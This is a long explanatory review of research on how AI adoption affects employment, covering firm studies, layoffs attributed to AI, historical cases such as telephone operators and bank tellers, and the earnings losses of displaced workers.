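European firms seem to have gained from AI without cutting jobs. Using data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the US, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent in the short run, with no loss of employment. Workers at firms that adopted AI also earned higher wages. The productivity gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms and came from more capital per worker.

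The researchers matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rate in place of its own, to separate AI's effect from other differences between firms. A well-run German manufacturer may adopt AI early and also grow quickly, but its management has no influence on how many similar American manufacturers use AI. A worldwide boom in the manufacturer's industry could still bias the result, because it might raise both adoption in America and productivity in Germany.

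In an American study, researchers at Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, and the data firm Revelio Labs followed 21,599 firms. Headcount grew by 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption at firms that spent at least about $30 per employee a month on AI (Ellison, 2026). These firms also added entry-level staff, while lower spenders saw no such gains.

This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs. A company that has just raised money or won customers may both buy more software and hire more people. Ramp's clients also include an unusually large number of technology firms. But the study shows that firms can use AI heavily and still hire entry-level workers, though the American integrator study might suggest otherwise.

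Headcount can also miss work that firms used to buy from outside. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses payment records to compare firms' spending on AI with their spending on online freelance marketplaces. Among the firms most reliant on freelancers, each one-dollar drop in freelance spending came with a rise of about three cents in AI spending. An employer could therefore replace a lot of freelance writing or design with AI without changing its payroll. Freelancers are also easier to drop than employees, so they may be affected earlier.

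### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink that describes several problems with comparing AI adopters to other firms, even though this seems more direct than comparing exposed and unexposed occupations. Firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, employers may act before they adopt, and effects can spread to firms that don't adopt.

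Remote work is an example of the first problem. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that remote work makes firms more likely to adopt generative AI, and that within a firm, the jobs that went remote were more likely to start using it. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes firms hire fewer juniors. If both are right, junior hiring would fall more at AI adopters even if AI had no effect on hiring. The parallel trends that Hosseini and Lichtinger found up to the end of 2022 count somewhat against this explanation, because remote work had become widespread in 2020.

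The Danish and American studies probably both underestimate the effect of AI, because their comparison groups include some AI users. Many Danes use chatbots at workplaces that do not encourage them, and many American firms use AI without advertising for an integrator.

Effects on competitors can make AI appear to protect jobs when it reduces them overall. Suppose two law firms each have 100 lawyers. One adopts AI, which lets it handle each case with 20 percent less labour, and wins 25 percent more cases, all of them from the other firm. The adopter still needs 100 lawyers (100 × 0.8 × 1.25), while its competitor now needs only 75. A study comparing the two would find that the adopter employed 25 more lawyers than its competitor, although AI had eliminated 25 jobs in total.

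Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can miss an effect entirely if employers act before adopting it. For example, if a law firm that uses AI and one that doesn't both stop hiring associates because they expect AI to do the work, the comparison shows no difference in hiring.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects are small in Denmark. The 11 occupations' share of the country's working hours and earnings stayed at about 20 percent, and 99.5 percent of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their pay. This is fairly convincing for people who have jobs, but the survey went only to employed people, so it left out graduates who hadn't been hired. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible cause of the decline in early-career jobs.

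Comparing whole industries avoids part of the problem, because an industry includes both the adopter and most of its competitors. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Europe and the US. Industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, but AI use had no clear link with employment. In the example of the two law firms, this method would count all 25 lost jobs if other industries offered a good comparison.

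### How many firms use AI

The figures in the table depend mainly on which firms each survey covers and whether it gives large employers more weight. The Census Bureau's figures cover November 2025 to January 2026 and come from a supplement to its regular business survey. The highest figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

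| Firms | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| All US firms (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| All US firms, weighted by employment (Census Bureau) | 32% |
| Very large US firms in information, professional services and finance (Census Bureau) | 50–60% |
| Ramp's clients | Over 50% |
| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |

The industries that employ many highly educated people are thus well ahead of the average. SIEPR reports that the Census Bureau's unweighted figure had risen to about 20 percent by mid-2026. Firms in the supplement had expected 22 percent within six months, so adoption may have been slightly slower than they planned.

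Many firms that adopt AI make only limited use of it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers mainly used it to write, analyse documents and search for information. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Given such limited use, it makes sense that many employers have seen little effect on staffing so far.

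### What executives report and expect

Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. Two percent of firms in the Census Bureau's supplement reported a fall in employment. SIEPR notes that 5 percent of firms in the bureau's data reported any effect on employment, and that gains were as common as losses.

These survey answers are good evidence that few firms have replaced large parts of their staff, but weaker evidence about hiring, because executives may not count people they would otherwise have hired. A manager who leaves two junior posts empty during a weak year may not know whether AI was the reason. Surveys also usually count firms equally, so a bank that cuts thousands of jobs can have the same weight as a shop with five employees.

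Executives expect somewhat larger changes soon. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 of them and found that companies on balance expect AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies plan deeper cuts to routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expect to add more technical positions. Most had done little more than buy subscriptions to AI tools, so their plans may change as they learn what the tools can do.

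Employers' predictions have been wrong before. In an April 2024 survey of 804 US hiring managers, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, 78 percent expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. The ADP payroll data show no unusual rise since then in departures among young workers in exposed occupations; employers hired fewer young people instead.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

US employers attributed 87,714 announced job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures quoted by Ellison. That was 22 percent of all announced cuts, but equal to only about 0.05 percent of people in work.

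Some prominent supporters of AI doubt these explanations. According to press reports cited by SIEPR, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs. The investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that have far too many staff. Both men have a financial interest in AI's reputation, which gives them a reason to play down its harm. But employers also have a reason to blame AI, since investors may prefer news of automation to news of falling sales or excessive hiring.

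Comparing the announcements with surveys gives some support to the doubters. If AI were causing more than a fifth of job cuts across the economy, one might expect more than 2 percent of firms to report reductions. The comparison isn't conclusive, because 50 large companies cutting 1,750 jobs each would account for nearly all of the 87,714 cuts but barely affect a survey of thousands of firms.

Departures are a better test of whether adopters are replacing existing staff with AI, because replacement should increase them. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors' departures fell at adopters relative to other firms. Their data end in early 2025, however, and the layoffs of 2026 may be different. The 2026 cuts attributed to AI are probably a mixture of cuts where AI really replaced workers, cuts that would have happened anyway, and cuts made in anticipation of what AI will soon be able to do.

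Firms that use AI to replace workers may later need to hire people again. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. It kept the assistant, so people regained only part of the work.

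## Occupation histories: how long roles have lasted

Offices have used generative AI for only about four years, which is too short to show how long an occupation can last once machines can do its main task. Two occupations affected by older technologies lasted for decades before shrinking sharply. The number of US telephone operators was still growing half a century after the first automatic exchange opened, and bank tellers kept their jobs for about three decades after cash machines spread. Among highly educated workers, radiologists have prospered alongside AI so far, while translators have lost work and pay.

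### Telephone operators

Operators originally connected every telephone call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, dates the first automatic exchange to 1892, in La Porte, Indiana. The Bell System, the group of AT&T companies that ran most of the US network, didn't open its first fully automated office until 1921. According to Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, 32 percent of Bell telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the conversion was completed in 1978.

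The number of telephone operators rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 in the middle of the century, even though more callers were dialling for themselves, because demand for calls grew so quickly. By 1984 it had fallen to 40,000.

AT&T was slow to automate partly because operators, besides connecting calls, took messages, gave the time and summoned the police. Feigenbaum and Gross argue in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that call switching affected nearly every other activity in the business, so AT&T had to adapt both the company and the machinery before it could automate. The theory of bundled tasks applies here to a whole firm. Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets until the equipment improved. According to Price, AT&T finally changed its mind because operators' wages rose steeply during and after the First World War.

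Converting an exchange took two to three years of preparation, including regulatory approval, new telephones and new directories. The switchover itself took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated these switchovers from company archives and local newspapers, then compared towns that had converted with towns that hadn't. In converted towns, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. These losses didn't show in the national total, which was still rising.

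The researchers used family trees on a genealogy website to trace more than 27,000 operators to the next census. Operators over 25 whose town had converted were about 7 percentage points less likely than similar operators elsewhere to be working ten years later. Those from converted towns who had jobs were more often in lower-paid occupations.

Women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. Many became secretaries, often in industries that had not previously employed any, and others worked in restaurants. The lost jobs had made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment, though high turnover meant that as many as 10 to 15 percent of a generation might have held one at some point. Other employers did not always make up for the loss, and young women's employment suffered more in towns that depended on manufacturing and where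 the Great Depression had weakened demand.

Experienced operators fared worst, whereas in the ADP payroll data, young workers in AI-exposed occupations have fallen behind. One reason may be how employers cut jobs. A telephone company removed most of a town's local switchboard work in one night when it switched to dial service, so experience did not protect operators. Employers adopting AI have mostly hired fewer beginners instead. If AI became able to do an occupation's remaining work as suddenly as dial service took over switchboard work, older workers in that occupation might be hurt more.

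### Bank tellers

US banks installed ATMs in large numbers from the 1970s. Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI* recounts the economist James Bessen's finding that ATMs cut the number of tellers an average urban branch needed from about 20 to about 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. At 13 tellers each, banks needed about 54 percent more urban branches to employ as many tellers as before (20/13 ≈ 1.54).

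The number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, while banks installed some 400,000 ATMs, according to Bessen's figures as quoted by the technology trade association CCIA. Cheaper branches were probably only part of the reason, because states and then Congress also lifted restrictions on where banks could open them.

The decline came later, when online banking gave most customers little reason to visit a branch. ATMs had taken over one of the teller's tasks. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's economic database, shows 342,000 full-time tellers in 2007, 332,000 in 2010 and 183,000 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of customers who named a branch as their main way of banking fell from 36 percent to 9 percent, according to the investment company Vanguard.

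Vanguard also partly credits a law Congress passed in 2000, which gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink ones and made it possible to do all banking remotely. Full-time teller employment kept rising for another seven years. Removing a legal barrier can therefore be necessary for displacement without causing it immediately.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 tellers in 2025, including part-timers, and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. How much these changes affected a particular teller depended on when they started. Fortune (2026) notes that ATMs threatened mid-career tellers in the 1980s much less than many forecasters had suggested. But someone who started at 25 in 2007 would have seen almost half of the full-time teller jobs disappear by age 43.

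Teller jobs also lasted as long as they did because ATMs could do so little. For decades the machines dispensed cash but could not open accounts, and only later did the internet and the smartphone threaten the rest of the job.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, demand for radiologists has grown. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres, and a persistent shortage of radiologists that the American College of Radiology calls a crisis. Hinton has since said that his remarks were too broad, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

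The College lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale, and Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts over 700. Yet in 2025, US diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places, 4 percent more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, more than 48 percent above its 2015 level. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over those years, so the real increase was closer to 10 percent.

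One explanation for radiologists' success is that AI could do less of their work than its test results suggested. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, but most products detect only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's scans. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied the training data. To the extent that this explanation is right, radiologists' success offers little reassurance to occupations in which one general-purpose model can do most of the tasks.

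AI can spread widely without being much use, as an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms did. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra per scan for using it, and by 2010 they used it for about 74 percent of mammograms. But a study of 43 clinics found that those with the software did 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

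Radiologists do other things besides reading scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, reading took 36 percent of their time, and the rest went to supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and other tasks. If AI did all the reading, 64 percent of the work would remain, and hospitals would need 56 percent more scans to keep every radiologist busy (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56).

That calculation overstates how well bundling protects many radiologists. A reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out that the study's total includes meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures that not all radiologists do. A radiologist who spends 70 percent of the day reading scans would need the number of scans to more than triple.

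Demand for scans has risen quickly before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 percent more productive with X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans within a year. None of them lost their jobs. Results came back sooner, so doctors ordered more scans, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

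Ageing also adds to demand, since older people need more scans, but populations age too slowly for this to be the main reason for a 60 percent rise in eight years. It is harder to say how much ageing contributes to the present shortage, partly because a new radiologist needs about five years of training after medical school, so supply responds slowly to demand. AI may already have reduced the number of radiologists hospitals need for a given number of scans, but with so many vacancies this effect would be hard to see.

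### Licences, signatures and insurance

Rules on who may read a scan are another reason radiologists have kept their work. The FDA treats imaging software as either assistive or autonomous. With assistive software, a licensed doctor has to read the scan and sign the record, and the maker only has to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. Makers of autonomous software must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as a blurred one.

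IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous products, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it has to refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. A company that retrains a model needs new approval, so the products on sale usually lag behind the best AI.

A hospital would also need insurance. Mistaken diagnoses account for roughly a third of US malpractice payments, and insurers worry that a faulty program could harm many patients at once. Their contracts now often cover only diagnoses that a licensed doctor has reviewed. One insurer, Berkley, calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR got around this by promising to pay for the program's errors itself if clinics follow the FDA's conditions. More AI companies could make the same offer, without new legislation,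 if they became confident enough in their products.

The head of New York City's public hospitals, Mitchell Katz, says AI could already replace many radiologists if regulations allowed it. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that this would shift the risk to patients. Katz has a budget to balance and AuntMinnie is a news site for the radiology profession, so both have an interest in the question. If Katz is right even about routine screening, regulations rather than AI's weaknesses now protect those jobs, and changing the regulations could affect employment much faster than another decade of gradual improvement in AI.

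Lawyers have a similar protection. US states prohibit people without a licence from practising law, and in federal courts a lawyer has to sign every document filed for a client, certifying that they have made reasonable inquiries into the facts and the law. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Since 2021 Arizona has allowed people who aren't lawyers to own law firms. Outside investors may be keener than partners to replace associates with software, although a licensed lawyer still has to be responsible for the legal work.

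The medical rule protects more labour than the legal one. Under the FDA's conditions for assistive software, a doctor has to read each scan, which limits how many one doctor can handle. A lawyer has to make reasonable inquiries about a brief but need not have written any of it, so the legal rule limits each lawyer's workload less.

### Translators

Translators have competed with machines for longer than most professionals. Google Translate became available as a phone app in 2010. Google first used the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, for machine translation in 2017, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*. Few translators in the US need a licence, apart from those who interpret in court.

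At first, machine translation slowed the growth in translator jobs rather than reducing their number. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* shows that the number of US translators and interpreters rose steeply until about 2010, then grew very slowly. Their pay relative to other workers peaked at about the same time. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets and found that greater use of Google Translate was associated with lower translator employment. The number of US translators and interpreters has fallen in the past five years, and translators' share of US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak.

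Official counts suggest that most of the recent job losses among interpreters and translators were among the self-employed. The trade publication Slator cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, 32 percent of them self-employed. The Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* lists 73,900 in 2025, 28 percent of them self-employed. These figures imply that the number of self-employed workers fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of other workers stayed at roughly 53,200.

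| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 25,100 | 20,700 |
| Employees | 53,200 | 53,200 |

The percentages are rounded and the bureau revises its methods, so the match among employees is partly luck. The Financial Times figures cover only employees, so employment fell among them too over the longer period. The totals also include interpreters, many of whom work in person in hospitals and courts, so they probably understate the fall among people who translate documents.

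Pay has fallen more than the number of jobs. Many agencies now run the text through machine translation and pay freelancers only to correct the result, which the industry calls post-editing. One subtitle translator told the Financial Times that a large agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. To earn as much per hour, a translator would have to work more than three times as fast. But careful post-editing means comparing two texts line by line, and some translators say it is harder than translating.

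Many experienced translators refuse this work, so less skilled people have begun to do it. Autor and Thompson's model predicts this shift when machines take over the expert part of a job. But the model also predicts that employment will rise, and employment in translation has fallen. Clients probably don't need enough extra translation to make up for the labour saved. Some companies have also begun to publish machine translations without any human check.

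Salaried translators in the US had median pay of $60,170 in May 2025, still above the median of $50,980 for all US workers. The Financial Times reports that their typical pay has fallen below the whole-economy average for the first time. Both can be true if that average is the mean, which very high earners pull up.

### Work bought by the task

Demand for freelance translation fell much faster than the number of translators. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, new translation projects on major online marketplaces dropped by almost 50 percent, according to an Oxford index that the Financial Times cites. The official count of translators fell by about 6 percent between 2023 and 2025.

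A client who buys one translation at a time can decide with each document whether to pay a person, without giving notice, paying severance or reorganising anyone's work. An employer with a salaried translator has to consider everything else that person does before cutting the job. Freelance markets are therefore useful for seeing which tasks clients are willing to give to AI, but they are a poor guide to how soon employers will cut jobs.

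Translation is an extreme case even among freelancers. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that in the months after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in the more affected occupations saw their contracts fall by about 2 percent and their earnings by about 5 percent, relative to other freelancers. In a longer Upwork study, Siddiq and Zhang estimated that demand fell by about 7 percent. Some of the lost projects may have moved to other platforms or to direct contracts, so none of these figures measures only the work that AI took over.

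### Software developers

AI code-completion tools became widely available to software developers in 2022, but METR's trials suggest that they did not reliably save experienced developers time until some point in 2025. Counting from then, developers have worked with highly capable AI for less than two years.

Software job postings have partly recovered in that time. The job site Indeed's index, which sets February 2020 at 100, rose from 66 in early February 2025 to 72 at the start of May 2026, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, reported that software postings in June 2026 were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all occupations were close to theirs. Over 47 percent of software postings now mention AI, according to Fortune (2026).

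In early 2026, 69.3 percent of software postings were for senior roles, compared with about 14 percent across the economy. That was the highest share of any occupation Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) tracks. For every 100 software postings in 2020, there were 72.5 in June 2026. At that senior share, about 50 of them would be for senior developers and 22 for others. If half of software postings were senior before the pandemic, demand for senior developers has fully recovered and demand for everyone else has fallen by more than half.

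Job advertisements can rise while young people's employment falls. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15 percent rise in US software listings alongside a 20 percent fall in young developers' employment. This may be because some advertisements are for senior roles that graduates can't fill, and others are to replace people who have moved to another firm, which adds no jobs.

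The recovery may already be over. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) used data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and on the job changes of 124 million professionals, and found in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Demand for designers was at a record low, but product managers, who decide what a team should build, were doing well. Banks and manufacturers also hire many developers, so technology companies account for only part of the demand for them.

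The Bureau of Labor Statistics is more optimistic. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* counts 1.72 million developers in 2025, with median pay of $135,980, and projects 10 percent growth by 2035. The bureau counts computer programmers separately. There were only 121,200 in 2024, and *Computer Programmers* projects a 6 percent decline by 2034. Developers work out what users need and design the software, while programmers mostly write the code. The bureau thus assumes that people who design software will stay in demand once code takes little work to write, much as it expects accountants to outlast bookkeepers.

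### Call centre workers

Call centre jobs usually require no degree or licence, and beginners can learn them quickly. If credentials and long training protect workers from AI, these jobs should disappear sooner than radiologists' or lawyers' jobs. Revelio Labs found in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

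That is a decline of about 2 percent a year, slow enough for most employers to manage by not replacing people who leave. The decline is also hard to separate from the movement of jobs to cheaper countries. *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026 that, according to the Philippine industry association, its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that total Philippine employment in the industry is 2 million, nearly double its 2016 level, and that large American companies have cut thousands of support jobs in the United States.

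AI may even have helped move the jobs to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. An earlier study found a similar effect on eBay, where automatic translation raised exports by 17.5 percent. Job growth in the Philippines is therefore compatible with displacement elsewhere.

Growth in Philippine call-centre employment has also slowed. Nearly doubling in nine years requires growth of almost 8 percent a year, whereas 60,000 extra workers are about 3 percent of 2 million. If the two figures cover roughly the same firms, employment is still growing, but at less than half its earlier rate.

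### Comparing the lags

The table shows how long each occupation lasted after machines could do one of its main tasks. The dates are approximate, and in the more recent cases AI may not have caused the decline.

| Occupation | Machines could do a main task | Employment since then | Time before a clear fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone operators | 1892 | Peaked around 1950, then fell almost 90 percent by 1984 | About 60 years |
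| US bank tellers | 1970s | Steady until about 2010, then fell by over 40 percent | 30 to 40 years |
| US translators | 2010 (app) or 2017 (transformer) | Slow growth, then a fall from about 2021 | 4 to 11 years |
| US radiologists | 2017, for single conditions | Shortage | None after 9 years |
| US software developers | 2022 to 2025 | Fewer young developers, more senior vacancies | 1 to 2 years for the young, none yet overall |
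| Call centre workers worldwide | About 2022 | 5.3 percent below the 2023 peak | About 1 year |

The choice of start dates alone could explain why the lags appear to be getting shorter. Automatic switching worked in a small Indiana town in 1892, but for years afterwards AT&T found it inferior to operators on both cost and performance. Counting from 1919, when the Bell System began planning to adopt it, instead of 1892 cuts the operators' lag by almost half. For an operator in a converted town, there was hardly any lag. In radiology, the lag may have barely begun if the starting point is AI that can read most scans in an ordinary hospital.

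The recent cases are also unfinished. Radiologists have lasted nine years so far, and their employment could grow for another thirty years or start falling next year. An observer in 1990 could have cited tellers as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs, but that claim would have held for only about two more decades.

People also tend to choose cases because of how they turned out. Radiologists are often cited because a famous prediction about them failed, and translators because their work has visibly deteriorated. Many occupations changed too little for anyone to write their history. The payroll studies avoid this problem by selecting occupations based on their exposure to AI, not their outcomes, but they cover far fewer years.

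Even a fair sample of past occupations might mislead, because older machines changed little for decades, while AI improves within months, which is a reason to expect shorter lags. But some of AT&T's delay came from regulatory approval and from reorganising work that depended on operators, and better switching equipment did little to speed up either. Hospitals and law firms face the same kinds of delay with AI.

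## What happens to skilled workers who are displaced or not hired

The harm from a shrinking occupation depends on where its workers go next. Most people who lose a job find another, but those who have to change occupation often still earn less ten years later. Graduates who can't get a first job in their field can also fall behind for years, and surveys of displaced workers don't include them.

### Lasting losses after a layoff

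Korinek and colleagues estimate that displaced workers who find new work take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. Their estimate draws on a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan and on later research.

*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2021) used a US survey that followed the same people from 1968 to 1997. The table compares workers who lost a job with similar workers who had not lost one in the previous ten years.

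| Loss relative to similar workers | Stayed in the same occupation | Changed occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual earnings, year of job loss | 21% | 42% |
| Hourly wage, one year later | About 7% | 18% |
| Annual earnings, ten years later | Not significant | About 10% |

Time out of work explains much of the initial drop, but lower hourly pay explains most of what remains years later.

Changing occupation doesn't add to a displaced worker's pay loss if the new occupation pays better. Huckfeldt also examined nearly 25,000 workers who had lost one full-time job and found another, using the Displaced Worker Supplement, a set of questions added to the Current Population Survey every two years. In the baseline group, white male college graduates who lost their jobs outside a recession, weekly pay fell by about 5 percent for those who stayed in their occupation, 4 percent for those who moved to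 a better-paid one and 17 percent for those who moved to a worse-paid one. Moves up and down were about equally common.

Some of this gap may reflect differences between workers who change occupation and those who don't. An analyst who can't find another job as an analyst may have been a weaker candidate to begin with, and would then have earned less anyway.

*Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, a 2020 study of people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, found that losing an employer who paid unusually well accounted for only 11 percent of their lost earnings. It points instead to the loss of specific skills or of a good match between worker and employer. Tacit knowledge can make an experienced worker hard to replace, but it is worth little to the next employer if much of it concerns one company's clients and systems.

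### Losses when technology changes the old occupation

*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. The study used online job advertisements to measure how quickly each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017. Workers who lost jobs in the occupations where these requirements grew fastest had the largest pay cuts. According to a summary of the research, this was mainly due to people who left those occupations. New jobs in their old occupation required skills they didn't have, so they moved to lower-paid work where their existing skills were still useful.

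Retraining could solve that problem because the jobs still existed for people who learned the software. It would help less if AI did the work and employers wanted fewer people in the occupation, however well trained. The 45 percent therefore can't be applied directly to AI.

Goldman Sachs used the National Longitudinal Surveys to trace former workers from occupations that technology had shrunk since 1980, according to KTVZ. These workers took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their real earnings losses on re-employment were over 3 percent larger, Fortune reported in April 2026. They tended to end up in more routine jobs that needed less analysis and contact with people.

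### The first workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

Goldman repeated the analysis in October 2026, comparing people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that those who had lost AI-exposed jobs took about a month longer to find a new job and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for workers aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger workers. Many of the new jobs were also exposed to AI, so exposed occupations were still hiring, but these workers may have to move again.

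These results are early. The analysis covers more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, but only those who lost exposed jobs in 2025 count as the AI group. The latest survey was in January 2026, so hardly any of them had been out of their old job for a full year. People can also lose exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Technology companies were already hiring little for such reasons, which would also have lengthened a laid-off developer's job search. Ahn and Carollo's finding that exposed workers take longer to find work has the same weakness.

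Older workers have more trouble finding work after any kind of layoff. Lichtenberg quotes Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on everyone who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64, though some of the older group will have chosen to retire.

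Displaced workers in general are now less likely to match their old pay when they find new work. Among long-tenured workers who lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earn at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. The earlier group included people who lost jobs in 2021 and 2022, when a staff shortage made new jobs easier to find, so AI may not be the cause of the decline.

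Goldman found that younger workers cope better, but in the ADP payroll study, young workers in exposed occupations did worst. These findings seem to conflict because the two studies cover different people. The workers in Goldman's sample had held jobs, while most of the decline in the ADP data comes from young people whom employers never hired.

### Savings, skills and places to go

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to identify which exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of US workers, on four things:

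- savings that people could spend quickly, after subtracting unsecured debt
- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- how densely employment is concentrated in the places where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The average of the four, converted to a percentile, is the occupation's adaptive capacity. Some highly exposed occupations score very differently.

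| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 |
| Information security analysts | 54% | 97 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 |

The quarter of occupations most exposed to AI employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million work in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, mostly clerical and administrative jobs. Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers have good savings but only moderate adaptive capacity, because their skills are relatively specialised or more of them are near retirement.

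The highest shares of vulnerable workers are in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many administrators. San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco are below the national average. That could change quickly if technology companies laid off many developers at once, because the index counts all local employment, not openings in a particular line of work.

The skills score has a similar problem. An analyst's skills transfer well to many other occupations today, but AI can also do much of the work in those occupations. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that if AI made whole skills redundant across many occupations, people whose skills transfer well today might have different options in future. Their index is a more convincing guide to isolated layoffs than to a decline across white-collar work.

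Savings help in a more limited way. They let people pay their bills and search for longer, but the longer search rarely leads to much better pay. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that severance worth two months' earnings had no economically significant effect on later wages. A well-paid analyst may therefore get through a year without work more comfortably than an office clerk but still take a large pay cut in the next job.

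### What a degree protects against

Studies disagree on whether education reduces the cost of losing a job. Manning and Aguirre cite American research in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for those who hadn't finished high school. Graduates may have more to lose, since employers invest more in training them. Swedish research found smaller losses among more educated workers. Lichtenberg reports that in Goldman's study of earlier technologies, workers who were younger, college-educated or urban had cumulative losses over ten years about half as large as those of other technology-displaced workers.

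A degree seems to help people stay in white-collar work. Korinek and colleagues calculated that in ordinary times, when unemployed managers and professionals find a job, it is outside white-collar work about 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. White-collar work here includes nursing and teaching, so moving outside it means becoming, for example, an electrician, a driver or a care assistant.

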